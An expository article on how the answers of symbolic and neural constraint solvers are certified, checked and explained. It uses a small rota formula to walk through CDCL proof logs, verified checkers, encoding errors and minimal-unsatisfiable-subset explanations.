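# Explaining and auditing the answers of neural and symbolic solvers

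## What it means to justify, explain or audit an answer

Many practical tasks require choosing values for a set of unknowns that together satisfy a list of conditions. A hospital assigns nurses to shifts, a chip designer looks for an input that makes a circuit malfunction, and a puzzle reader fills in a Sudoku. Computer scientists call these constraint problems. A solver is a program that returns a solution to such a problem or reports that none exists. Symbolic solvers search using explicit logical rules that programmers wrote. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on the same problems, and these learned solvers usually return only an answer.

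Neural and symbolic solvers both make mistakes. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2026) note that symbolic solvers help to verify transport software and match kidney donors with patients. The paper also cites many reports of solvers that returned solutions breaking the constraints, or wrongly reported that no solution, or no better one, existed. Justifying an answer means giving evidence that it is right. Explaining it means telling a person why. Auditing it means reviewing it later from the surviving records, often because somebody has complained.

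### Variables, clauses and a formula without a solution

The plainest constraint problem is satisfiability, or SAT. Its variables take only the values true and false. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true, and a formula is a list of clauses that must all hold together. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. A small formula, F, will serve as the running example:

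F = (a or b)(a or not b)(not a or c)(not a or not c)

It may help to read F as a staff rota, with a for "Ana works on Monday", b for Ben and c for Carla.

- (a or b): Ana or Ben works, or both do.
- (a or not b): Ben works only if Ana does.
- (not a or c): if Ana works, so does Carla.
- (not a or not c): Ana and Carla do not both work.

No rota meets all four clauses. If Ana stays at home, Ben has to come in under the first clause and stay away under the second. If Ana works, Carla has to come in under the third and stay away under the fourth. If any one clause is removed, a rota exists.

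Other constraint problems allow more values and richer conditions. A Sudoku has 81 cells with nine possible digits each, and it can be rewritten as a SAT problem with one true-or-false variable for every pair of cell and digit, 729 in all. SAT matters outside logic because problems can be rewritten this way. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) lists hardware and software verification, planning and scheduling among the fields where problems are routinely translated into SAT, and mentions solvers that can handle millions of variables.

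### Is it right, why is it so, and how did the solver find it?

Suppose a program receives a formula F and returns "unsatisfiable". A certificate is evidence that lets someone check that the verdict is right. An explanation is an account of why F has no solution, in terms a person can follow. The mechanism is the procedure that produced the verdict. People often ask for "the reasons" and mean any of these three, and a program can supply one without the others.

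A program could simply count, returning "unsatisfiable" whenever a formula has more clauses than variables. F has four clauses and three variables, so the program's answer is correct, and its mechanism is transparent. But the count is not evidence that F is unsatisfiable. Changing the last clause to (a or not c) keeps the counts the same but makes the formula satisfiable, with a, b and c all true, and the program still returns "unsatisfiable".

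This is a real hazard for learned solvers. Selsam and colleagues observe that it is easy to build collections of SAT problems on which "crude statistics" predict every verdict. A network trained on such a collection could get every answer right while learning almost nothing about satisfiability. So they generated their training problems in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed by one negation in one clause, much like the change to F above.

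Suppose the counting program had a second module that printed the paragraph about Ana, Ben and Carla. Every sentence in that paragraph is true, and a reader who follows it has good grounds for believing that F has no solution. However, the program used none of this reasoning to reach its verdict. The paragraph justifies the answer and explains the formula, but it is not a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes how the answer was produced. A reader who mistook it for a faithful explanation would overrate the program, and would find out only on a formula like the altered F.

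Even a sound solver's search can differ from the explanation given for its answer. A solver that tries b first will derive that a must be true if b is true (by the second clause) and also if b is false (by the first), and will reach the conflict over c both times. The argument that starts from Ana reaches the same result more simply. A nurse who wants to know why there is no rota is better served by the simpler argument, while an engineer looking for a bug needs the actual search.

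Mathematicians, too, can have a certificate for a result without an explanation of it. Lance Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. When his advisor asked for the intuition instead of the details, he "had nothing". The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the same problem on a larger scale in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results produced by AI. Some came with certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and apparently almost none of them had yet been understood by a human.

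### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a standard statement of the idea that a program should deliver evidence with every answer. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, which the user has to trust. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness, or certificate, w. A separate program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x.

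Their introductory example is testing whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, is bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. A conventional program returns only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a certifying program returns the colouring, and the checker examines each line. If the answer is no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate along the loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. The user must understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but she need not know that every graph without such a colouring contains an odd loop, or how the program found this one.

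McConnell and colleagues insist that a checker be simple and that it be easy to understand why the certificate proves the answer. A certificate therefore explains why an answer is correct, but not how the program found it. McConnell and colleagues point out that certificates protect against wrong algorithms as well as faulty implementations, and let people use programs far too complicated for them to understand. This makes certificates attractive for neural networks, since the checker never has to look inside the network.

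When a checker rejects an answer and its witness, the user has to discard both without knowing whether the answer was wrong or only the witness. When it accepts, it shows only that the answer to that particular input is correct. McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program has a certifying version, in a weak sense of the term, that is not substantially slower. But the construction needs a formal proof that the original program is correct, and no such proof exists for a trained network that errs on some of its inputs.

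A certificate also applies only to the problem as the checker received it. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) raises this concern about Lean, where a bug in the checker is less of a worry than a theorem wrongly translated into the checker's language, which would make the machine verify something other than what people meant. Similarly, if a clerk mistypes one condition of the rota, the proof can be valid but for the wrong rota. An auditor therefore needs the original conditions as well as the proof. With both, she can repeat the check years later, whereas with only the verdict she would have to solve the problem again.

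### Why "no solution" is harder to certify

In SAT, a "satisfiable" answer is much easier to check than an "unsatisfiable" one. If a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, the satisfying assignment is the certificate. The checker goes through the clauses once and looks for a true literal in each, which takes time proportional to the length of the formula. Selsam and colleagues tested their network on problems with 40 variables and, on average, almost 200 clauses. Forty variables allow about 1.1 trillion assignments, but checking a given one requires inspecting only those 200 or so clauses.

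If the solver reports "unsatisfiable", a certificate must show that every assignment fails, so no single assignment can serve as one. F has eight assignments, and the argument about Ana rules them out in two groups of four. McConnell and colleagues name a resolution proof as the witness, which is a chain of steps that each derive a new clause from two earlier ones. The chain for F is short. The first two clauses give a, the last two give not a, and these contradict each other. They warn that for other formulas the proof may be exponentially long, so that each added variable can multiply its length. Each step is still easy to check, but there may be too many steps to write down.

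Some checkable form of proof gives every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate exactly if NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. Short means that the certificate's length, and the time to check it, stay below a fixed power of the input's length. The equivalence holds because SAT is in NP and every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it.

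Most theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P, the class of problems that a program can solve quickly, differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast SAT solver's run would certify either verdict and NP would equal coNP. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow still ranked P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Ten days earlier, AI models had proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Because of that news, Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

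In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which theorists had long worked with. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with three entries per clause) needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that counts the solutions of a formula in less than exponential time, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's, in which the exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n) instead of n. In principle, the record of a run that ends with a count of zero is a certificate of unsatisfiability of less than exponential length, but it is still far longer than the polynomial length that NP requires, so the result does not close the gap.

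The algorithm has no practical use either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the choices in OpenAI's paper that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes anything a computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the conflict-driven search that modern SAT solvers rely on.

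The theory concerns the worst case, and many formulas, including F, have short refutations. SAT lacks a guarantee that every "no" answer has a short certificate, but some other problems have one. Odd loops are one example of such certificates, and linear equations provide another. McConnell and colleagues show that whenever a system of linear equations has no solution, one can multiply the equations by suitable numbers and add them so that the left side becomes zero and the right side does not. For example, subtracting x + y = 1 from x + y = 2 gives 0 = 1.

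Claims of optimality raise the same problem. "This is the shortest tour through these cities" contains a claim that is easy to check, that the route visits every city, and one that is hard to check, that no shorter route exists. The second is a "no solution" claim. The usual way to certify it, as McConnell and colleagues describe, is to divide all possible tours into groups, such as those that use a certain road and those that avoid it, and to compute a lower bound on the length of the tours in each group. If none of these bounds is below the length of the tour in hand, that tour is optimal. They cite a tour of 85,900 cities that was found by a heuristic and then proved optimal in this way. If some bounds are lower, an optimality gap remains, and we know only that the tour is within, say, two per cent of the best.

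### Looking inside a network

A symbolic solver can write down its deductions as it makes them, but a neural network has no deductions to write down because of how people build it. A network takes in a problem as numbers and performs a long calculation on them. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple operation to them, such as replacing negative values with zero, and the last layer produces a score for "satisfiable". The weights start out random. For each training example, a program compares the score with the right answer, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. Selsam and colleagues repeated this over millions of SAT problems, each labeled only as satisfiable or not.

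Nothing in that procedure rewards steps a person could follow. No weight stands for the variable a, or for the rule that Carla works if Ana does. A weight typically contributes to many answers, its effect depends on the other weights, and quite different sets of weights can compute the same thing. A reader with a printout of every weight would have a complete description of the mechanism but learn almost nothing from it. Fortnow, listing obstacles to proving P ≠ NP, remarks that no one really understands why neural networks are as powerful as they are.

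Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the procedure anyway, mostly by studying activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on a given input. They often use a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a formula from the network's activations. They run the network on thousands of formulas, record its activations, and use an ordinary solver to label each formula with the property, such as whether the variable a must be true in every solution. They then train the classifier and test it on new formulas. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. The classifier may be relying on something correlated with the property, such as the number of clauses, or, if it is powerful enough, working out the property itself. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the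 information may be present in a form that the classifier cannot detect.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a given set of activations to reach its verdicts. The experimenter sets those activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and lets the calculation continue. If the verdicts change, the activations mattered, but perhaps only because the replacement values were unlike any that occurred in training and disrupted every later layer. If the verdicts stay the same, another part of the network may have served the same function. A good case that the network uses a particular piece of information usually needs both a probe, to suggest that the activations represent it, and an ablation that changes only the verdicts that should depend on it.

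Inspecting a network's activations sometimes yields evidence for its answer as well as a hypothesis about its mechanism. When Selsam and colleagues' network classified a formula as satisfiable, they could almost always extract a satisfying assignment from its activations, although nobody had trained it to produce one. Anyone can check such an assignment clause by clause, even if the account of how the network found it is wrong.

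## A satisfiability solver that proves its answer

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause to the formula that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. These learned clauses speed up the search and, if the formula is unsatisfiable, also serve as a proof of that. If the solver writes them to a file in order, a much simpler program can check the proof without repeating the search.

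### Solving F step by step

The four clauses of F, numbered, are:

1. (a or b)
2. (a or not b)
3. (not a or c)
4. (not a or not c)

Suppose the solver first tries setting a to false. Clause 1 then holds only if b is true, so the solver sets b to true. This step is called unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. Both literals of clause 2, a and not b, are now false, so the clause fails and the solver has reached a conflict.

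The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Clause 2 failed because a was false and b was true, and clause 1 had forced b to be true. A single resolution step combines clauses 1 and 2, cancels b against not b, and leaves the clause (a). The solver adds (a) to the formula and withdraws its guess. In the rota, this means Ana must work.

Because (a) is in the formula, the solver sets a to true without guessing. Clause 3 then makes c true, which makes clause 4 false. The solver has no guess left to withdraw, so it reports that F is unsatisfiable.

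On a large formula, many guesses may be active when a conflict occurs, but often only a few of them caused it. The learned clause then excludes every other assignment that contains those few guesses, so the solver never has to explore those assignments.

### Checking the log

The proof log of this run has two lines, the clause (a) and the empty clause. The empty clause has no literal that could be true, so a formula that implies it has no solution.

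The checker ignores the solver's guesses and tests each line by reverse unit propagation (RUP). It assumes the opposite of the line, propagates, and accepts the line if it reaches a conflict. For (a), it sets a to false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 2 false. Every solution of F must therefore have a true, so the checker adds (a) to its own copy of the formula. For the empty clause, there is nothing to assume, so the checker propagates from (a). Clause 3 forces c to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The checker accepts the empty clause, confirming that F is unsatisfiable.

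Without clause 4, Ana and Carla may work together, and the other three clauses have two solutions. Both make a and c true, and they differ only in b. Suppose a faulty solver still reports "unsatisfiable" and logs (a), (not c) and the empty clause. The checker accepts (a) as before. To test (not c), it sets c to true. The clause (a) makes a true, and all three remaining clauses then hold whatever b is. Propagation stops without a conflict, so the checker rejects the log. If it had accepted (not c), it would also have accepted the empty clause, because a and clause 3 force c to be true, and the log would have wrongly "proved" that no rota exists.

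A true line can also fail the test. For example, a log for F containing only the empty clause would fail, because F has no one-literal clause to start propagation. The solver therefore has to log steps small enough for the checker to verify.

### Branching heuristics

Many solvers use VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum) or one of its descendants to choose which variable to guess. VSIDS first appeared in the solver Chaff in 2001. The solver gives every variable a score and, at each conflict, raises the scores of the variables involved. It also regularly shrinks all scores so that recent conflicts count for more. When it needs to guess, it picks a value for the unassigned variable with the highest score.

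Suppose the scores rank b first and the solver guesses that b is false. Clause 1 makes a true, clause 3 makes c true, and clause 4 fails. CDCL learns (not a) from clauses 3 and 4, which prevents the same conflict over c from recurring when b is true. With a false, clause 1 makes b true, clause 2 fails, and the solver reports "unsatisfiable". This log consists of (not a) and the empty clause, whereas the earlier log began with (a). Both logs pass, because a formula without solutions implies both a and its negation.

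The log doesn't record the scores, and the checker can check it without them. A solver that guessed at random would reach the same verdict, given enough time. "Variable a had the highest score" would not explain to a nurse why there is no rota. The score influenced the calculation, as a weight does in a neural network, but neither is a reason why F has no solution. Engineers can therefore let a neural network make the guesses without making the verdict less reliable, as in some solvers discussed later.

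Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, shuffled the clauses and literals of formulas that the solver CaDiCaL handled easily. Solving time rose by 738 per cent on average. Shuffling does not affect whether a formula has a solution, but it changes the order in which CaDiCaL first considers the variables.

### Why CDCL works so well

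Nobody fully understands why CDCL can solve huge industrial formulas. With perfect guesses, it could match the length of any resolution proof to within a polynomial factor. But finding a short resolution proof is NP-hard even when one exists, so CDCL's success probably depends on the kind of formulas engineers produce.

Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, review the earlier explanations and find none sufficient. The ratio of clauses to variables predicts the difficulty of random formulas but not of industrial ones. Some researchers looked for backdoors, sets of variables that make the rest of the formula easy to solve once their values are fixed. In industrial formulas these sets are often large, and their size correlates only weakly with solving time. Others noted that industrial formulas fall into loosely connected clusters, but theorists have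 found strong counterexamples to that explanation.

Zhang and colleagues compared solving times on 766 hardware designs. For each design they generated formulas to test whether the circuit could first enter a bad state at step 1, step 2 and so on up to step 100. CaDiCaL's solving time grew linearly with the size of the formula for 333 designs, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148. They could not classify the other 17. With a solver that lacked clause learning, growth was linear for only 169. The ratio of clauses to variables and the degree of clustering were much the same in the easy and the hard designs. Treewidth, a measure of how far a formula's structure is from a tree, was also similar in both groups, and it was low throughout, which should have made every design easy.

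Singh and colleagues propose a different property, which F illustrates. Clauses 1 and 2 share only the variable a with clauses 3 and 4. Clauses 1 and 2 imply nothing about a beyond the clause (a), which contradicts clauses 3 and 4. A solver that has derived (a) can therefore ignore b. Logicians call (a) an interpolant because it follows from one part of the formula, contradicts the rest, and mentions only variables that both parts share. A proofdoor is a chain of interpolants through a formula split into several parts.

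Singh and colleagues prove that a formula with n variables and a proofdoor of k chunks has a resolution proof of length at most proportional to n·k·c·3^(w+s). Here c is the largest number of clauses in any summary, and w measures how tangled the chunks are. Each clause of a summary depends on at most s clauses of the summary before it. If k and c grow no faster than n, and w and s grow no faster than log n, the proof's length is polynomial in n.

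Zhang and colleagues analysed CaDiCaL's proof logs to test whether the solver had in effect derived each summary before moving on to the next chunk. Among the designs for which the test finished, 102 of 133 with linear growth showed this pattern perfectly, compared with 7 of 18 with exponential growth. The summaries they computed for the exponential designs also grew exponentially. However, about half of the tests timed out, including three quarters of those on exponential designs, and the theory assumes an ideal solver that always guesses well. Proofdoors are therefore a promising but unsettled explanation. Users can still trust a checked verdict, because the checker does not depend on any theory of why the search was fast.

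### Proof formats and verified checkers

Real proof logs look much like the two-line example. In the popular DRAT format, a solver writes a line for every clause it learns and another for every clause it deletes. The deletions keep the checker's copy of the formula small. DRAT also allows some clauses that do not follow from the formula, provided that adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For instance, a solver may introduce a new variable d as shorthand for "Ana and Ben both work". The clauses that define d do not follow from the original formula, but any rota that satisfies the formula also satisfies them once d has the matching value.

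A DRAT checker has to find out for itself which earlier clauses it needs. The LRAT format adds this information to each line. If the new clauses in the log for F have the numbers 5 and 6, the log becomes:

- 5: (a), from clauses 1 and 2
- 6: the empty clause, from clauses 5, 3 and 4

The checker visits the listed clauses in order and does not search.

*Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriPB, which works with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Clause 1 becomes a + b ≥ 1, and clause 2 becomes a + (1 − b) ≥ 1. Adding them gives 2a + 1 ≥ 2, or 2a ≥ 1. Dividing by two and rounding up gives a ≥ 1, which is the learned clause (a).

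Inequalities help most when a contradiction comes from counting. Ten pigeons cannot fit into nine holes if each hole takes only one, but the length of any resolution proof of such facts grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. In the experiments in *LeanCSP* (Manrique and Szeider, 2026), VeriPB proofs of the pigeonhole problem stayed almost constant in length, while a SAT solver's DRAT proofs grew exponentially. VeriPB also handles optimisation. A solver that has found a rota with 40 hours of overtime can add the condition "at most 39". If it then derives a contradiction, it has proved that 40 is the minimum.

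A checker may also contain bugs, so several groups have proved their checkers correct. Tan, Heule and Myreen did this in *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr* using HOL4, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Lammich's proof in *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* extends down to the low-level code that the computer translates into machine instructions. VeriPB can rewrite a log into a simpler form for a verified program called CakePB, so that only CakePB has to be correct. Vandesande and colleagues argue against verifying the solver itself because verified solvers tend to be slower.

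### Solver bugs and competition rules

Bugs turn up even in mature solvers. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) tested seven solvers for SMT, which extends SAT with arithmetic and other kinds of data. Their automatically altered formulas exposed 29 previously unknown critical bugs. *Once4All* (2025) reported another 45 bugs in three SMT solvers, of which developers confirmed 43. Most caused crashes and existed only in development versions, but four were soundness bugs, which can produce a false verdict. Users notice a crash, but they can't tell from the verdict alone that an "unsatisfiable" is false, which is why they need a proof.

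The SAT Competition, in which research groups compare their solvers, therefore requires evidence for their answers. Its *Output Format* for 2026 requires a solver to answer SATISFIABLE, UNSATISFIABLE or UNKNOWN. In the Main track, the solver must also supply an assignment for every satisfiable formula and a proof file for every unsatisfiable one. The *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualify any solver that gives a wrong answer or a wrong certificate. Solvers that AI systems wrote or tuned compete for separate prizes but must meet the same requirements.

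The SAT Competition makes exceptions. According to its *Competition Tracks*, solvers whose techniques cannot yet produce certificates may enter an Experimental track, and the Parallel track requires only satisfying assignments.

The organisers of the pseudo-Boolean competition, which is for solvers that work with inequalities, allow uncertified answers in their main tracks. On one of their results pages, *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), they warn that an "unsatisfiable" answer "is not reliable". They check only that no other solver has found a solution, and they treat claims of optimality the same way. If every solver that answers makes the same mistake, this check will not catch it.

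### What checking costs

A solver can write proofs and still solve almost as many problems. In the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), one version of the solver RoundingSat solved 393 of 492 decision problems without a proof log and 392 with one. The checkers confirmed 244 of its 249 "unsatisfiable" answers. The drop was larger for other solvers. HitPBO solved 308 optimisation problems, while its proof-logging variant solved 248. The overall winner, Local-PB, solved 399 decision problems but did not enter the certified tracks.

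Checking a proof takes longer than logging it. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) estimated that checking takes roughly as long as solving, and much less time for LRAT proofs. They gave checkers 45,000 seconds per formula, nine times the solvers' limit, and counted a formula as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. For MaxSAT, the optimisation version of SAT, Vandesande and colleagues found that logging added little time in most cases, but checking remained a challenge.

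Parallel solvers are harder to check. MallobSat, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, runs many CDCL solvers at once and lets them exchange learned clauses, but merging all their logs into one file creates a bottleneck. In *Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving*, Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues (2026) instead attach a small checker to each solver. The checker tests every clause as the solver learns it and issues a fingerprint computed with a secret key. Other checkers accept the clause only if the fingerprint is valid. On up to 1,216 cores, this added less than 33 per cent to the running time on average. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), from the group behind MallobSat, reports that solving takes less than 20 per cent longer with formally verified checkers than with unverified ones.

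In the 2026 SAT Competition, the group entered a fast variant, Quick, and a proof-checked one, Safe. Quick won the Parallel track by solving 300 formulas in up to 1,000 seconds each, while the runner-up solved 282. Safe performed "significantly weaker overall", according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). Checking is only part of the reason. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues explain in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (2026) that Quick relies on the solver Kissat and a chain of tools that simplify the formula first, whereas Safe needs CaDiCaL to get the logs it requires.

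Real-time checking also leaves no proof behind. This may be acceptable for an engineer who tests a circuit every night, but an auditor a year later has nothing to recheck. The Karlsruhe group has since developed a proof format that parallel solvers can write, and checkers can read, in parallel.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Some proof logs are far too long for anyone to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They used a SAT solver to find a colouring for n = 7,824 and to prove that none exists for n = 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

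Philosophers had already debated such proofs over the four-colour theorem, which holds that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through more than a thousand cases. Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning follow every step. Nobody could survey this one, so he argued that the theorem rested partly on a computer experiment. He compared the situation to a community that accepts theorems on the word of a brilliant Martian called Simon.

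Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability is not part of what a proof is. In his view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that traditional proofs with long calculations also rest on trust that somebody calculated correctly.

Verified checkers have since strengthened the replies. Georges Gonthier checked a complete proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, and Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp did the same for the Pythagorean triples result. Simon is a better model of a neural network that returns only a verdict than of a SAT solver, because someone who doubts the solver can write her own checker and run it on the log.

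All this settles whether the theorems are true but not why, so Tymoczko's complaint still holds on that point. However, a long log does not mean that no short explanation exists. Manrique and Szeider had a solver prove that 15 points, each joined to all the others, cannot be coloured with 14 colours so that joined points always differ. This is easy to see, because each point needs its own colour, yet the solver's certificate took up 391 megabytes. When they added a constraint that stopped the solver from trying the same colouring with the colours swapped, the certificate shrank to 10 kilobytes.

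Researchers can also use unreadable logs as data. Zhang and colleagues used them to study how CaDiCaL reasons, and Vandesande and colleagues note that proofs can speed up the search for explanations people can follow.

### When the encoding is wrong

The clerk who mistyped a condition of the rota could get a valid proof about the wrong problem, as Szeider (2026) also points out in *PBLEAN*. Experts make subtler mistakes, and Manrique and Szeider give an example that ordinary testing would probably miss.

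The task is to sort the numbers from 1 to n into three classes so that no class contains two numbers and their sum. (A number may be added to itself, so 1 and 2 cannot share a class.) This is possible up to n = 13. Programmers often speed up such searches by excluding variants of the same solution. For this task, a programmer might assume that reversing a solution always gives another solution, and keep only those that come before their own reversal in dictionary order.

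With this constraint, the problem remains solvable for every n up to 12, with 45 solutions left at n = 12. But at n = 13, every solution to the original problem reads the same in both directions. A solution cannot come before itself in dictionary order, so the constraint removes them all. The solver correctly reports that the altered problem is unsatisfiable, the checker accepts the proof, and the programmer wrongly concludes that 13 numbers cannot be sorted.

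Manrique and Szeider's LeanCSP would reject the constraint. The user states the original problem in Lean and must prove there that any added constraint is safe. Here she would have to prove that reversal turns solutions into solutions for every n, and that it can turn any solution into one that meets the constraint. Both statements are false. With three numbers, putting 1 in one class and 2 and 3 in another is a solution, but reversing it puts 1 and 2 in the same class, which isn't allowed because 1 + 1 = 2.

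Once the user has proved that a reformulation is safe, LeanCSP translates the problem into inequalities and passes them to an outside solver. It then checks the solver's VeriPB proof inside Lean. Manrique and Szeider proved that this translation never loses a solution, so an error in the solver can make the check fail but cannot produce a false theorem. They used LeanCSP to prove that the limit with four classes is 44.

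The extra work is moderate, and one proof about a reformulation covers every size of a problem. For Sudoku, the proof that the version with nine possible digits per cell is equivalent to the one with true-or-false variables took 653 lines of Lean. Checking the largest test cases took less than two minutes each when the solver used the proved constraints. Logging the solver's reformulation steps in VeriPB is an alternative to LeanCSP that would also expose the faulty constraint, one instance at a time. The danger is in the common practice of adding the constraint by hand and certifying only the final answer.

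Users of LeanCSP still have to trust Lean's core, its compiler, and their own statement of the problem. A nurse would be more likely to notice an outdated rule in that statement if the solver showed her which rules conflict, in words she uses at work.

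## A constraint solver that explains its answer to a person

A hospital manager who learns that no rota can satisfy all the rules usually wants to know which rules to change. A proof log is little help, because its lines may be clauses with dozens of variables, some of which nobody at the hospital has ever seen.

The unfamiliar variables appear when modelling software translates the problem for the solver. Suppose a planner writes that one of two jobs must wait for the other, (x + 4 ≤ y) or (y + 6 ≤ x), where x and y are their starting times. Solvers typically cannot process an "or" between inequalities, so the software adds two true-or-false variables, p and q, and passes on three simpler rules: if p then x + 4 ≤ y, if q then y + 6 ≤ x, and (p or q). The solver may then fill its log with clauses about p and q. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues describe a second difference between proofs and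 explanations in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025). A proof step can derive a long clause for later use, whereas an explanation step should derive a simple fact, such as the value of one variable.

### Finding the rules that conflict

Most of the rules in a large rota are unrelated to any given conflict, so a solver can help by leaving them out of its explanation. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of constraints that conflict, but stop conflicting if any one is removed.

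If we add a fifth clause to F, (b or c), meaning that Ben or Carla works, there is still no rota that satisfies every clause. The standard deletion algorithm leaves out each clause in turn and uses a solver to check whether the rest can be satisfied. If they can't, the algorithm permanently removes the clause. Otherwise, it puts it back.

- Without (a or b), Carla can work alone, so the clause stays.
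- Without (a or not b), Ben can work alone, so the clause stays.
- Without (not a or c), Ana and Ben can work without Carla, so the clause stays.
- Without (not a or not c), Ana and Carla can work together, so the clause stays.
- Without (b or c), there is still no rota, so the clause drops out.

The MUS is F itself. For m constraints the algorithm needs at most m checks (*From Errors to Proofs*, 2026), but each check is itself a satisfiability problem. *A Scalable Algorithm for Minimal Unsatisfiable Core Extraction* (Dershowitz, Hanna and Nadel, 2006) saves time by starting from only the clauses the solver used in its refutation. The refutation of F in the previous section never used (b or c), so this method would have removed that clause at once.

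F is the only MUS here. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) explains that a constraint belongs to every MUS if removing it makes the remaining constraints satisfiable, and this is true of all four clauses of F.

Other problems have several MUSes. Suppose the fifth clause is (not a) instead, because Ana is on leave. If the algorithm tries leaving out (not a) first, the remaining clauses still conflict, and it ends with F again. If it starts with the two rules about Carla, it can leave out both, and ends with a different conflict: Ana or Ben must work, Ben works only if Ana does, and Ana is on leave. Neither set can lose a clause without becoming satisfiable, though F has four clauses and the other has three. Finding the smallest MUS is harder in theory than SAT, as Espasa, Gent and colleagues (2021) note in *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen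 and Paper Puzzles*.

### Explaining one step at a time

A MUS shows which rules clash but not how. For F, the MUS is the whole formula, so the reader still has to work out the argument about Ana. *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns, 2020) breaks such arguments into steps. Each step combines a few known facts with a few of the user's own constraints to derive a new fact, which later steps can use. The method also works for problems that have a solution, such as a Sudoku.

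Suppose row 7 of a Sudoku reads 4 1 9 7 3 8 _ 2 5. The open cell must be 6. To explain why, a program adds the assumption "this cell is not 6" to the known digits and the rules. No solution remains, so the program can extract a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS). One MUS contains the assumption, the eight digits and the rule that no digit repeats in row 7. Under the assumption, the cell would have to hold one of the other eight digits, all of which are already in the row. All ten items are necessary for the contradiction. Without the 4, for example, the open cell could be 4 and the first cell 6.

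Removing the assumption from this MUS leaves the explanation that the eight digits and the row rule together imply the 6. Bogaerts and colleagues show that every non-redundant explanation of a fact corresponds to exactly one MUS of this kind, and vice versa. Any program that finds MUSes can therefore find explanations.

The same cell may have another explanation. Suppose row 8 has a 6 in column 2 and row 9 has a 6 in column 5. The 6 in the bottom right block must then be in row 7. The block's other two cells in that row hold 2 and 5, so the 6 must go in the open cell. This explanation uses four digits and three rules, seven items instead of nine. Yet in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) discuss a Sudoku step with explanations of seven and nine items, and judge the nine-item one easier to understand.

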